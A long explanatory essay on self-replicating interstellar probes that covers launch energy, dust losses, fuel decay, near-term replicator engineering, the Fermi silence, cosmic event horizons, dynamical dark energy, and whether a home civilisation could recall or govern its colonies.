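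The launcher is also harder to build than its efficiency suggests. Even if a probe could withstand 100,000 times Earth's gravity, a coilgun would need a barrel about 60 million kilometres long, roughly the distance from the Sun to Mercury, to accelerate it to 0.8*c*. Armstrong and Sandberg mention lasers and particle beams as ways to avoid long barrels, and say they would be very surprised if no method worked.

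A civilisation that wanted to colonise only the Milky Way could manage with far less, since one slow probe might be enough. By the same rocket equation, a 30-gram replicator that brakes from 0.1*c* by fission needs a probe of about 0.4 kg. Sending it takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ joules, including launch losses. Humanity uses that much energy in 17 seconds, based on the present power use of 20 trillion watts that the space engineer Alex Ellery (2025) gives in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*. A 500-ton replicator would need a probe of 6,300 tons and about nine years of the world's present energy use. This would be a huge project for today's world but a minor one for a civilisation with even a small part of a Dyson swarm. The energy needed for a first launch is therefore unlikely to stop anyone who already has a working replicator.

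### Dust

Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable parts of their design. They assume that a probe can survive an impact of 800,000 joules, about the energy of a grenade blast. At 0.99*c*, a grain of 1.5 × 10⁻¹² kg hits that hard. To expect one survivor, the home civilisation must launch

*R* = exp(*dA*ρ)

probes, where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies, about 13 billion light-years away, with a cross-section of one square centimetre and 2.79 × 10⁻²⁸ dangerous grains per cubic centimetre, they get *R* = 30.7 and decide to send 40. (The inputs they print give about 34.)

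Because the dust density is in the exponent, ten times as much dust would raise the number of probes needed per galaxy from 31 to 31¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Launching that many antimatter probes would take billions of years instead of 8,310 seconds. Armstrong and Sandberg say that with ten times the dust it would be difficult to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda. But their formula implies a much longer range. A probe would suffer the same losses over a tenth of the distance, so 31 probes per target would still be enough out to 1.3 billion light-years. That region contains several million galaxies, about a thousandth of the original list.

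The true dust density may well be lower than they assume. Their figure comes from an upper limit that astronomers derived from the absence of an X-ray halo around a distant quasar, and they hold it constant even though the expansion of space will thin the dust during the flight.

Only heavier grains would destroy slower probes, and these are rarer. By the same method, even ten times the dust would require only about two dozen fusion probes per galaxy, or fewer than two fission probes. However, these figures assume a cross-section of one square centimetre, and 35 tons of uranium at that width would form a needle 18 kilometres long. A thicker probe would hit far more grains, although it could also carry shielding and survive harder impacts.

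Because dust is much denser inside galaxies than between them, Armstrong and Sandberg concede that it may be impossible to launch intergalactic probes straight from the Sun. They suggest staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way (a parsec is 3.26 light-years), each of which would need its own power supply and launchers. This would add little time on a cosmic scale, but six hours of the Sun's output would no longer be enough to power the whole project.

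### Engines and electronics that must last

The probe's mass also depends heavily on the efficiency of its braking engine. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 90 per cent of the theoretical maximum for fission, while current reactor designs can exceed 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, the fission probe would weigh about 3,500 tons instead of 35. Launching the whole fleet would still take only about two days of the swarm's output, but the fleet would need some 30 times as much uranium-235 as Mercury is likely to contain. A magnetic sail, which would slow the probe by pushing against the target galaxy's magnetic field, could remove most of the need for fuel, but Armstrong and Sandberg leave it out to keep their estimate conservative.

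The probe must also still work when it arrives. A ten-light-year hop at 0.1*c* takes 100 years, about twice as long as the Voyager spacecraft have been flying. Reaching Andromeda at 0.5*c* takes five million years, and the longest flights take billions. Armstrong and Sandberg expect an inert payload to survive such flights, but they do not examine how its electronics would age. They also assume that the probe repairs minor damage on the way, so some of its machinery must stay powered and working. Ellery (2022) points out in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that a machine able to copy itself can also repair itself. In flight, though, it has only the materials it carries.

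Nuclear fuel also decays. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket burns deuterium and tritium, and tritium has a half-life of about 12 years. It decays into helium-3, which also fuses with deuterium and releases about as much energy, so a probe could carry helium-3 from the start, as Freitas's ship does. Uranium-235 is a more serious problem. Its half-life is 700 million years, during which a probe at 0.5*c* travels roughly 350 million light-years. Most of the galaxies listed as targets for the fission probe are several times farther away. The fission design could cross the Milky Way or reach nearby galaxies, but most of its fuel would decay before the end of the longest flights.

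### What engineers can build now

In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) note that building a self-replicating machine has been much harder than proving that one can exist. They think the main task for a probe's AI would be to adapt the design to the materials it found in each star system.

In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) designed a probe around technology that existed or seemed close. It weighs about 70 kg, excluding the spare parts for its copies, and has 18 square metres of solar panels. A robotic arm collects metal powder and organic material from asteroids, a 3D printer makes parts from the mixture, and the arm assembles them. The probe can copy its mechanical parts, which make up roughly 70 per cent of its mass. The computers, sensors, wiring and solar cells for every copy have to come from Earth.

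The probe can copy 70 per cent of its mass, but most of that is mining and printing equipment, so copying saves little launch mass. Each copy still needs 23 kg of parts from Earth, while a probe that cannot copy itself would weigh only 25 kg. Borgue and Hein calculate that launching the self-copying version becomes cheaper only after about 17 copies, or after four if it could copy 90 per cent of its mass.

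Replication also stops when the imported parts run out. Even a probe that could make 99 per cent of itself, but not its chips, could never have more descendants than the sets of chips that left Earth. Only a system that makes every essential part can spread through a galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that individual probes do not have to do this. They could rely on partial copying, repairs, scavenging and spare modules, while mature bases occasionally launched new probes. Each probe would be simpler, but the bases would still have to manufacture the chips.

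Borgue and Hein concluded that full replication was not feasible with the AI and 3D printing of 2020. They thought AI was too immature to run large mines and factories without human help, though it has advanced a great deal since then. The other obstacle was that the machines for printing electronics and solar cells were heavy, complex and hard to copy.

Ellery is working on that obstacle. In 2022 he reported that his group had 3D-printed electric motors and had identified a way to print neural-network circuits from materials that should be available in every star system. According to Planetary Perspectives' *Cosmic Clue*, the group has also extracted aluminium from simulated lunar soil and printed it into working hardware. Ellery calls self-replication "imminent", but these are separate steps towards it. To demonstrate it fully, a machine would have to mine and refine materials, then print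 and assemble a complete copy of itself without outside parts, and the copy would have to do the same.

Propulsion has also made partial progress. Japan's IKAROS and NASA's NanoSail-D have flown with solar sails, which use the pressure of sunlight and need no fuel. Breakthrough Starshot is a plan to use powerful lasers to push gram-scale sails to about a fifth of the speed of light. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* calls it "technically uncertain" but uses it to show that interstellar probes can be much smaller and faster than ships with living crews. Starshot's craft would fly past their target, whereas a replicator has to stop. Ellery describes a proposal by the geneticist George Church for probes weighing billionths of a gram or less, with sails that widen to slow them down on arrival. Ellery considers larger self-copying machines more feasible in the near term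 and thinks they may be developed before interstellar propulsion.

### Does the silent sky show that such probes are impossible?

Other civilisations may have had billions of years to send probes, so if probes are cheap to launch and spread quickly, some should probably be here by now. Hart in 1975 and Tipler in 1980 argued that because none are here, no such civilisations exist. Someone confident that other civilisations exist could instead conclude that the probes must be impossible or extremely difficult to build.

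Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the argument from the Milky Way to the whole universe. In his model, "infections" start at random in different galaxies and spread outwards at a fixed speed, and no new observers can arise in the regions they have filled. If they spread at 0.1*c* and the first ones start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one infection per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by today. Near the speed of light, one per billion is enough. Armstrong and Sandberg earlier calculated that probes travelling at 0.5*c* could have reached the Milky Way from 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago.

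How strongly a silent sky counts against the feasibility of such probes depends on how likely silence would be if they were feasible. Suppose somebody is 90 per cent confident, before looking at the sky, that the probes can be built. If they can't be built, the sky is certain to be free of them. If they can, the sky might still be silent because civilisations may be rare. If the chance of silence in that case is 50 per cent, seeing no probes lowers the person's confidence only to 82 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, it lowers their confidence to 8 per cent.

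There are good reasons to think silence is fairly likely. Ellery thinks that complex life rarely evolves, in which case there may be nobody to send probes. Researchers have also paid relatively little attention to alien artefacts in the Solar System, as *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes. Ellery estimates that about 10,000 carbon-rich asteroids are candidate sites, and that finding a human-sized object on them would require images with a resolution of ten centimetres. His 2025 paper adds that traces of asteroid mining would be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes. This weakens his 2022 argument that the lack of evidence strongly suggests no other technological species exists. Conspicuous engineering is easier to rule out, and infrared surveys have found no Dyson swarms around single stars or across whole galaxies. But Armstrong and Sandberg point out that probes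 could settle the Milky Way inconspicuously, using one swarm or a few small power stations.

Kipping also considers a selection effect. If infected regions produce no observers, all observers must live in uninfected regions, however easy the probes are to build. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), he replies that a half-filled universe is a brief stage in a rapid transition, so observers would need unusual luck to live in the empty half. He estimates that infections must start at a rate of only about 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years to be consistent with what humans observe. That estimate depends on how one reasons from one's own existence, and philosophers disagree about how to do this.

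Others suggest that we see no sign of aliens because of choices the aliens make. Ellery objects that such explanations require every civilisation, and every group within it, to hold back, as do Armstrong and Sandberg. Carl Shulman, on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, makes a similar objection to the idea that probes would never return the resources spent on them. He estimates that a probe could eventually harvest 10²⁵ times the energy used for its journey.

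Armstrong and Sandberg apply the same objection to a technological ceiling, since it would have to stop every species, whatever technology it invented. The objection is weaker here because the laws of physics are the same for all species, even if their goals differ. If electronics cannot survive a long flight, or if no compact machine can make all its own parts, the limit applies everywhere without any coincidence. The silent sky therefore supports a physical obstacle more strongly than a universal choice, although it supports the idea that civilisations are rare at least as strongly.

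Axel Kowald suggested in 2015 that copying errors would accumulate over the generations until the probes stopped working, a problem called "error catastrophe". Ellery replies that error-correcting codes can protect the instructions, and precise measurement and calibration can keep the manufacturing accurate. He also expects probes to fill the galaxy in only 24 generations if each builds two copies, but that count ignores the shortage of unvisited stars nearby. With ten-light-year hops, both the codes and the machinery that reads them would have to survive 10,000 rounds of copying.

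## How much of the universe could they reach, and when does contact end?

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan sends no probes beyond a certain distance, because the universe's expansion is speeding up and the probes could never arrive. Cosmologists attribute this acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space and makes up about 69 per cent of the universe's total energy. The acceleration also limits how far messages can travel, so the home civilisation loses contact with most colonies outside its own group of galaxies.

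### The event horizon

Cosmologists describe the expansion with the scale factor, *a*(*t*), which is the size of the universe at time *t* relative to its size today. It equals 1 now and will equal 2 when the distances between remote galaxies have doubled. In a short time *dt*, light travels a distance *c dt*. On the comoving grid this counts as only *c dt*/*a*(*t*), because the grid has stretched. The total comoving distance that light can cover from now, *t*₀, to the infinite future is

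*D* = ∫ *c dt* / *a*(*t*), from *t* = *t*₀ to *t* = ∞.

*D* is the distance to the event horizon. Nothing sent now can ever reach a galaxy beyond it. *D* can be finite even though the travel time is infinite, because each year adds less to *D* than the one before, as in the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ….

The value of *D* depends on how fast *a* grows. Let *H* be the expansion rate and *H*₀ its present value, and let Ω<sub>m</sub> and Ω<sub>Λ</sub> be the shares of matter and dark energy in the universe's energy today. Leaving out radiation, which hardly matters now, the rate follows

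(*H*/*H*₀)² = Ω<sub>m</sub>/*a*³ + Ω<sub>Λ</sub>.

Matter thins out as space expands. In the standard model of cosmology, called ΛCDM, dark energy does not, so it comes to dominate. Writing *u* for 1/*a* turns the horizon integral into

*D* = (*c*/*H*₀) ∫ *du* / √(Ω<sub>m</sub>*u*³ + Ω<sub>Λ</sub>), from *u* = 0 to *u* = 1.

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord uses 14.4 billion light-years for *c*/*H*₀, 0.308 for Ω<sub>m</sub> and 0.692 for Ω<sub>Λ</sub>. With these values, the integral is about 1.146 and *D* is 16.5 billion light-years. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (Friedman, Kaiser and Gallicchio, 2013) uses slightly different parameters, which give 16.7 billion light-years. In a universe containing only matter, the integral would be infinite and there would be no horizon.

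The event horizon lies somewhat beyond the distance at which galaxies recede at the speed of light, which is 14.4 billion light-years. Light sent today can still reach galaxies between the two distances, because the expansion carries the light outwards too. Many visible galaxies are nevertheless out of reach, because telescopes show them as they were long ago, when they were much closer. Ord calculates that less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe are still within reach, even for a signal at light speed.

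### How far the probes would get

Expansion also slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. Its momentum falls in proportion to 1/*a*, so a probe launched at 0.5*c* would slow to 0.28*c* by the time distances had doubled. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated their reach figures for probes that coast in this way. A probe that regained its speed, or a chain of colonies that each launched new probes at full speed, would get farther. At a steady fraction of light speed, the reach is that fraction of *D*.

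The first two columns of figures below come from Armstrong and Sandberg. The others use Ord's parameters for both kinds of journey, with his density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light-years.

| Launch speed | Armstrong and Sandberg's reach | Galaxies | Updated reach, coasting | Galaxies | Updated reach, steady speed | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 1.24 billion parsecs (4.0 billion light-years) | 116 million | 4.3 billion light-years | 300 million | 8.2 billion light-years | 2.1 billion |
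| 0.8*c* | 2.33 billion parsecs (7.6 billion light-years) | 762 million | 8.1 billion light-years | 2.0 billion | 13.2 billion light-years | 8.7 billion |
| 0.99*c* | 4.09 billion parsecs (13.3 billion light-years) | 4.13 billion | 14.2 billion light-years | 10.8 billion | 16.3 billion light-years | 16.4 billion |

The newer parameters change the distances only slightly. Armstrong and Sandberg used a faster present expansion rate and a larger share of dark energy, which would put the event horizon at about 15.5 billion light-years. The galaxy counts differ much more. Ord estimates that 17.5 billion galaxies lie within the event horizon and rounds this up to 20 billion because the density is so uncertain. That is nearly five times Armstrong and Sandberg's largest figure. His region has almost twice the volume because it extends as far as light could reach, not just as far as a coasting probe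 could. He also assumes more than twice as many galaxies per unit of volume, whereas they count only "bright" ones. Neither difference means that the probes would perform better.

Speed affects how much matter probes could reach far more than the choice of parameters does, because volume grows with the cube of distance. At a steady 0.1*c*, probes could reach only a thousandth of the matter that light can. Below about 0.002*c*, they could not escape the Milky Way's gravity from Earth's position, though they might still be able to fill the galaxy.

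Ord calculates that probes at any steady speed would reach half of their accessible galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 per cent within 100 billion. Stars will still be burning then, since the smallest last trillions of years.

### Colonies that can never report home

A probe can reach galaxies from which no message can return. In Olson (2022), *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, the horizon distance is a "travel distance budget" that every stage of a mission uses up. Suppose that probes travel at a steady speed *v*, given as a fraction of *c*, to a galaxy at comoving distance *R*. The colony and the home galaxy then exchange *n* messages in turn, starting with the colony's first report. The journey uses *R*/*v* of the budget and each message uses *R*, so the exchange is possible only if

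*R*/*v* + *nR* ≤ *D*.

The farthest colony that probes can found is at *vD* (*n* = 0), and the farthest that can also get a message home is at *vD*/(1 + *v*) (*n* = 1). At 0.5*c*, these distances are 8.2 and 5.5 billion light-years. The smaller sphere has 30 per cent of the volume of the larger one, so 70 per cent of the colonies could never tell the home galaxy that they existed. Faster probes settle more galaxies, but they also raise this share, from half at 0.26*c* to a value approaching seven-eighths near the speed of light.

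Olson discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence concerned only with its home planet would still want distant resources, for computing or defence. Olson replies that colonies unable to signal home would be worth nothing to such a superintelligence, so it should stop expanding where contact with home would end. Someone who valued distant colonies for their own sake could have a reason to continue. Expansion could also continue without a shared purpose, if each new colony had its own reason to settle the next galaxy.

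### Why later messages reach less far

The later an order is sent, the smaller its reach, because the integral for *D* starts when the order is sent. Once dark energy dominates, *a* grows exponentially, doubling about every 12 billion years, and the remaining comoving reach halves in the same period. With Ord's parameters, the reach falls from 16.5 billion light-years today to 8.1 billion in 12 billion years, 4.1 billion in 24 billion years and 2.0 billion in 36 billion years.

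The most distant colonies therefore pass out of contact first. The table gives Olson's estimates of how many one-way messages the Milky Way and its neighbours could exchange in turn, except for the Virgo cluster figure, which was calculated with the same formula. The last column, based on Ord's parameters, gives the latest time a signal could leave and still arrive.

| Destination | Distance in light-years | Messages possible | Last signal leaves, in years from now |
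|---|---|---|---|
| NGC 300, a nearby large galaxy | 6 million | 2,770 | 137 billion |
| IC 342 group | 11 million | 1,510 | 126 billion |
| Virgo cluster | 50 million | 330 | 100 billion |
| Perseus–Pisces supercluster | 230 million | 70 | 74 billion |

Contact would fade gradually. The expansion of the universe stretches a signal, so it arrives dimmer, at a longer wavelength and spread over a longer time than when it was sent. An observer at home would see events in a departing colony slow down and approach a final moment without ever reaching it. Nobody at home could learn how the colony developed after that moment.

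### An order whose answer never arrives

Suppose the home civilisation launches a probe today that travels at a steady 0.8*c* and founds a colony at a comoving distance of six billion light-years.

1. The journey uses 6/0.8 = 7.5 billion light-years of the 16.5 billion in the budget. The probe arrives about ten billion years from now, with 9.0 billion left, and reports home.
2. Twelve billion years from now, the report is still on its way. The home civilisation sends the colony an order anyway. The remaining reach is 8.1 billion light-years.
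3. The order uses six billion of that and arrives about 35 billion years from now. The colonists can read it and obey it.
4. They reply at once, but only 2.1 billion light-years of reach remain. The reply will never cover the six billion back to the home galaxy.

The first report arrives about 29 billion years from now, too late for the home civilisation to send a reply that would reach the colony.

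The home civilisation could hear a reply only to orders sent within about five billion years, before the probe had arrived. For another 12 billion years, it could send orders that the colony would receive, but it could never find out whether the colony followed them. Every sufficiently distant colony has a one-way period of about this length, because the reach takes 12 billion years to fall from twice the colony's distance to the distance itself.

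Only the expansion of space can put two probes permanently out of contact, however fast they fly apart. In a forum discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, one commenter suggests that probes flying in opposite directions near light speed would be beyond each other's influence. Another points out that velocities near light speed do not simply add. Two probes that leave home in opposite directions, each at 0.7*c*, separate at about 0.94*c* as measured from either one, so a signal from one can catch the other.

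### Where contact never has to end

These limits do not apply inside the Milky Way, because expansion does not stretch systems that gravity holds together, including planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies. The Milky Way belongs to one such system, the Local Group, which has about 55 members by Ord's count. Under ΛCDM, colonies within the group never cross the horizon, and there is no cosmological limit on how many messages they can exchange.

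The only physical limit on contact there is delay. A message to Andromeda and its reply would take five million years, but that time should eventually shorten because Andromeda and the Milky Way will merge.

When the universe is about 150 billion years old, more than ten times its present age, even the nearest groups of galaxies will be out of reach. Ord calls the time before this the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation. Colonies in the Virgo cluster, which has about 1,000 galaxies, will then be in contact with one another but not with the Milky Way. Most of the time that stars have left to shine falls in the era of isolation. The home civilisation can influence other groups during that era only through what it sends beforehand.

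### Is dark energy changing?

All these figures are based on the assumption that dark energy has a constant density. Evidence from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey in Arizona, has put that assumption in doubt. DESI measures a pattern that sound waves in the early universe left in the spacing of galaxies. Astronomers use this pattern as a ruler, which is about 500 million light-years long today. Its apparent size at different distances shows how fast the universe was expanding at different times.

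Physicists describe dark energy by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. If *w* is constant, the density changes in proportion to *a* to the power −3(1 + *w*), so it stays the same only when *w* = −1. To test for change, most analyses use the formula

*w*(*a*) = *w*₀ + *w*<sub>a</sub>(1 − *a*),

where *w*₀ is the present value and *w*<sub>a</sub> describes how it has changed. A constant density requires *w*₀ = −1 and *w*<sub>a</sub> = 0.

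*DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) used more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Its measurements alone fit the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, well, but the values they favour differ by 2.3 standard deviations (2.3σ) from those derived from the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3σ discrepancy about once in 370 tries and a 5σ discrepancy, the usual standard for a discovery in physics, less than once in a million. Combining DESI with the microwave background favours changing dark energy at 3.1σ, according to the Czech news report *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* (Centrum.cz). Adding data from exploding stars called Type Ia supernovae gives between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the supernova catalogue.

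The strongest of these results has since weakened. The Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, recalibrated its supernovae, and the preference for changing dark energy with that catalogue fell to 3.2σ. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) then combined the survey's full six years of data with DESI and the microwave background, and found *w*₀ = −0.82 and *w*<sub>a</sub> = −0.63, which is 3.0σ from constant dark energy. Without supernovae, the figure was 2.6σ. *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO, CMB* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tried five formulas for *w* with three supernova catalogues and found preferences for changing dark energy between 2.1σ and 3.7σ.

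These results reuse much of the same data, so they are not fully independent. A mismatch between surveys could also look like a change in dark energy. Mosregtoday's *Иллюзия новой физики*, a Russian news report, describes a test in which Samsuzzaman Afroz and Suvodip Mukherjee compared distances from one supernova catalogue with those from DESI and found that the two did not agree as general relativity requires. Once they allowed for the mismatch, the data were again compatible with constant dark energy. The recalibration makes this explanation more credible, but supernova calibration errors cannot explain the 2.6σ signal that remains when supernovae are excluded.

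Specialists still disagree about how strong the evidence is. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans said she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Centrum.cz reports that DESI's analysis of its full five years of data, covering 47 million galaxies and quasars, should appear in 2027.

### Futures with a different horizon

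If the density of dark energy changes over time, the constant Ω<sub>Λ</sub> in the horizon integral becomes a term that depends on *u*. If *w* is constant in the future, the term is Ω<sub>Λ</sub>*u*<sup>3(1 + *w*)</sup>, and the integral is finite only when *w* is below −1/3. This is also the condition for dark energy to accelerate the expansion. The main possibilities are listed below.

- **Between −1 and −1/3:** the horizon remains but lies farther away. If *w* stayed at −0.82 for ever and the other parameters did not change, it would be at about 23 billion light-years and would enclose 2.6 times the present volume.
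- **−1/3 or above:** the horizon disappears. Probes could in principle reach any galaxy, and a reply from any colony would eventually arrive.
- **Below −1:** dark energy grows denser and the reachable region shrinks. The expansion would eventually tear apart even galaxies and planets, an outcome known as the Big Rip, so colonies in the Local Group would lose contact too.

If the formula held indefinitely with Abbott and colleagues' values, there would be no horizon. *w* would rise past −1/3 when the universe is about 1.8 times its present size, and dark energy would then fade rapidly, leaving matter to dominate the expansion. But the formula is only a convenient fit to past expansion, and the data don't show that it will hold in the future. The same measurements are compatible with dark energy that fades for a while and then settles at a lower constant density, which would leave a larger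 but finite horizon.

Schilling also mentions the "remote possibility" of a Big Crunch, in which expansion reverses and the universe collapses. Galaxies would then move closer together, and colonies that had lost contact might regain it before the end. How far probes could travel before the collapse would depend on when it happened.

Even without a horizon, governing across such distances would be no faster. In the example above, the colony's reply would then reach home, but tens of billions of years after the order.

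## Could the home civilisation recall, overtake or govern what it has sent?

Inside the Local Group, the expansion of space never cuts a colony off from home, but contact alone does not give the home civilisation control. It can stop its probes only if it reaches them before they do what it wants to prevent, and it can govern a colony only if it has some way to make the colony obey its orders when they arrive.

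### Catching a probe in flight

Suppose a probe leaves at speed *v*, and *T* years later the home civilisation sends something faster after it, at speed *w*. Both speeds are fractions of *c*. The probe is then *vT* light-years ahead, and the pursuer gains *w* − *v* light-years on it each year, so it catches up after

*t* = *vT* / (*w* − *v*)

years, as measured at home.

For a radio signal, *w* is 1. If the home civilisation sends a signal 100 years after launching a probe at 0.5*c*, the probe is already 50 light-years away. The signal reaches it 100 years later, when it is 100 light-years from home. If the probe travels at 0.99*c* instead, the signal gains only a hundredth of a light-year on it each year and takes 9,900 years to catch up.

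Many probes would have landed long before that. A probe takes *d*/*v* years to reach a target *d* light-years away, and a signal takes *d* years. The order must leave within *d*/*v* − *d* years of the launch to arrive before the probe.

| Probe speed | Time for a signal sent after 100 years to catch up | Latest recall for a star 10 light-years away | Latest recall for Andromeda |
|---|---|---|---|
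| 0.1*c* | 11 years | 90 years after launch | 22.5 million years |
| 0.5*c* | 100 years | 10 years | 2.5 million years |
| 0.8*c* | 400 years | 2.5 years | 625,000 years |
| 0.99*c* | 9,900 years | 37 days | 25,000 years |

The catch-up times assume that the probe is still flying. The home civilisation has almost no time to reconsider when a fast probe makes a short trip. A long flight leaves plenty of time, even if the probe travels close to the speed of light, as long as it keeps a receiver running.

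A probe that obeyed a recall order would usually disable its replicator or fly past its target without stopping, because returning home would take far more fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probe must weigh about a million times as much as its replicator just to stop from 0.5*c*. To return at the same speed, it would have to stop, accelerate again and stop once more at home. Each step multiplies the starting mass by about a million, so the probe would have to weigh about 10¹⁸ times as much as its replicator.

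### Chasing the copies

Once the first probe has landed and copied itself, a recall must also reach all its descendants, which a broadcast can do quite easily. In the earlier example of ten-light-year hops, there are 1,024 colonies after 6,000 years and the front is 100 light-years out, so a signal from home would reach the moving front in about 102 years.

A recall also fails to stop the expansion unless every colony obeys. If each of about a thousand colonies has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing or ignoring the order, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one continues to expand. That colony could found another thousand in ten generations, particularly if the obedient ones have shut down and left their stars free. A recall that works almost everywhere may therefore delay the expansion by only a few thousand years.

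The home civilisation could send ships after colonies that disobey, but ships are slower than signals and each can visit only one place at a time. A ship at 0.1*c* that leaves after 6,000 years and flies straight to the front takes 1,200 years to arrive. By then there are 4,096 colonies. The home civilisation would have to build thousands of ships or send ships that copy themselves. Self-copying ships would take fewer resources, but they would start another expansion that somebody might later want to recall.

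### Fugitives whom nobody can catch

Some people may launch probes to escape the authorities. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine criminals or an oppressed group heading for the edge of the reachable universe so fast that it is too late to follow by the time the authorities work out which way they went. They think this is more plausible for a civilisation spread over several star systems. The fugitives could also leave in so many directions at once that the authorities could not chase them all.

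The expansion of the universe creates an event horizon, which makes some destinations unreachable for anyone who leaves too late. Without expansion, pursuers could always reach the fugitives' destination eventually. Suppose both travel at a steady 0.99*c*, and the pursuers leave 100 years later. The fugitives can then reach a shell of space 99 light-years thick that the pursuers cannot. Using Ord's figures for the horizon and the density of galaxies, the shell contains about 300 galaxies. The fugitives would need more than 300 billion years to get there, but some stars would still be shining.

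A radio signal sent from home up to about 165 million years after the fugitives leave could still catch up with them, but they would have no reason to obey it.

A government determined to prevent such escapes would do best to reach the fugitives' possible destinations first. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that it would have to send "police probes" to most of the universe, even if it had no other use for the territory. Since the fugitives themselves might settle very little, trying to stop them could cause a far larger expansion than letting them escape.

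### Can later, faster probes overtake the first ones?

The main objection to calling an early launch irreversible is that the first interstellar probes will probably be slow, so faster ones launched later could overtake them. In A. E. van Vogt's story *Far Centaurus* (1944), travellers spend 500 years reaching Alpha Centauri and find it already settled by people who left later in faster ships.

Interstellar travellers are stuck with the technology they left with, while engineers at home keep improving theirs (Kennedy, 2013). If every ship can expect a later one to overtake it, nobody has much reason to go first. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this the incentive trap. His "wait calculation" shows that the trap has a way out, because there is a best date to depart.

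Suppose that achievable speed grows by a fraction *r* each year, and that a ship leaving now would need τ years for the trip. Waiting one more year shortens the trip by about τ ln(1 + *r*) years. This is worth doing only if it saves more than the year spent waiting, which is the case as long as

τ > 1 / ln(1 + *r*).

Once the trip takes less time than that, a ship that leaves at once will arrive before any later one. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's result for a star six light-years away, with growth of 1.4 per cent a year. The best time to leave is about 635 years from now, when the trip would take 145 years. The formula gives a trip of only 72 years if speed grows by 1.4 per cent a year. Kennedy's 145 years fits if the energy available for the launch grows at that rate, because at low speeds a probe's speed rises with the square root of its energy.

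Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found much faster growth in the historical record. From a steam locomotive in 1804 to Voyager 1 in 2015, top speeds rose by about 4.7 per cent a year, doubling every 15 years. At that rate, waiting is pointless once a trip takes less than about 22 years. Because speed cannot keep doubling near the speed of light, Heller then assumed that the probe's kinetic energy keeps growing instead. His formula gives the speed at which no probe launched later can arrive first. The first two rows below are his results, and the others apply the same formula to more distant stars.

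| Distance to the target | Speed above which waiting no longer pays |
|---|---|
| 4.3 light-years (Alpha Centauri) | 0.196*c* |
| 13.5 light-years | 0.5*c* |
| 100 light-years | 0.93*c* |
| 1,000 light-years | 0.994*c* |

Heller does not claim that the historical trend will continue, and he warns that small changes in the growth rate greatly alter the results. Slower progress would make early probes harder to overtake. If speeds grew by only 1.4 per cent a year, a probe sent to Alpha Centauri at about 0.06*c* would be safe from overtaking.

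These calculations cover a single trip, but in an expansion by copying, later probes could also overtake earlier ones by copying themselves faster. If a second civilisation starts 6,000 years after the first and its probes need 50 years to copy themselves instead of 500, its front moves at 0.067*c* against 0.017*c*. It overtakes the first front 2,000 years after starting, about 133 light-years from home. By then the first civilisation would have settled at most about 40,000 of the galaxy's 250 billion stars, and the second could go around those and take nearly all the rest.

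However, the first colonies might be able to keep up. Kennedy's travellers cannot improve their ship, but a colony with a universal constructor can build new designs from plans sent by radio, which travel faster than any ship. A home civilisation on good terms with its early colonies could upgrade them instead of overtaking them. If the colonies refused the plans, or used them to outrun everyone else, the home civilisation would have been better off sending nothing.

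Overtaking also stops working once probes approach the limits set by physics. Engineers may well reach those limits before anyone has decided what the universe should be used for, especially if rivals are racing to launch. The first near-light-speed probes with short replication times would then carry whatever goals their builders had, and no later probe could overtake them to correct those goals.

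The speed at which a probe's launch becomes hard to undo therefore depends on the destination. For the nearest stars, a fifth to a half of light speed is enough, because the home civilisation has only about ten to twenty years to send a recall and later ships will probably arrive second. A probe to another galaxy has to travel very close to the speed of light. A ship at 0.99*c* could leave for Andromeda as much as 600,000 years after a probe at 0.8*c* and still arrive first. For a whole expansion, the speed of the front matters more than the speed of the probes. If the first front moves nearly as fast as any front can, a later one will never overtake it.

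### Orders that arrive two thousand years late

Suppose a colony 1,000 light-years away starts doing something its founders would have forbidden. The news takes 1,000 years to reach home. If the home government replies at once, its order arrives 2,000 years after the event. A force sent at the same time arrives 3,000 years after the event if it travels at 0.5*c*, or 11,000 years after at 0.1*c*. In the meantime, the people responsible may have died or changed their minds, or their successors may have built defences.

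The delay seems even longer if the colonists are machines or digital minds that think faster than people. The last column below assumes they run 1,000 times faster than human minds do now.

| Distance of colony | Order arrives after the event | Force at 0.5*c* arrives | Wait for the order, as experienced by the fast minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 30 years | 20,000 years |
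| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | 3,000 years | 2 million years |
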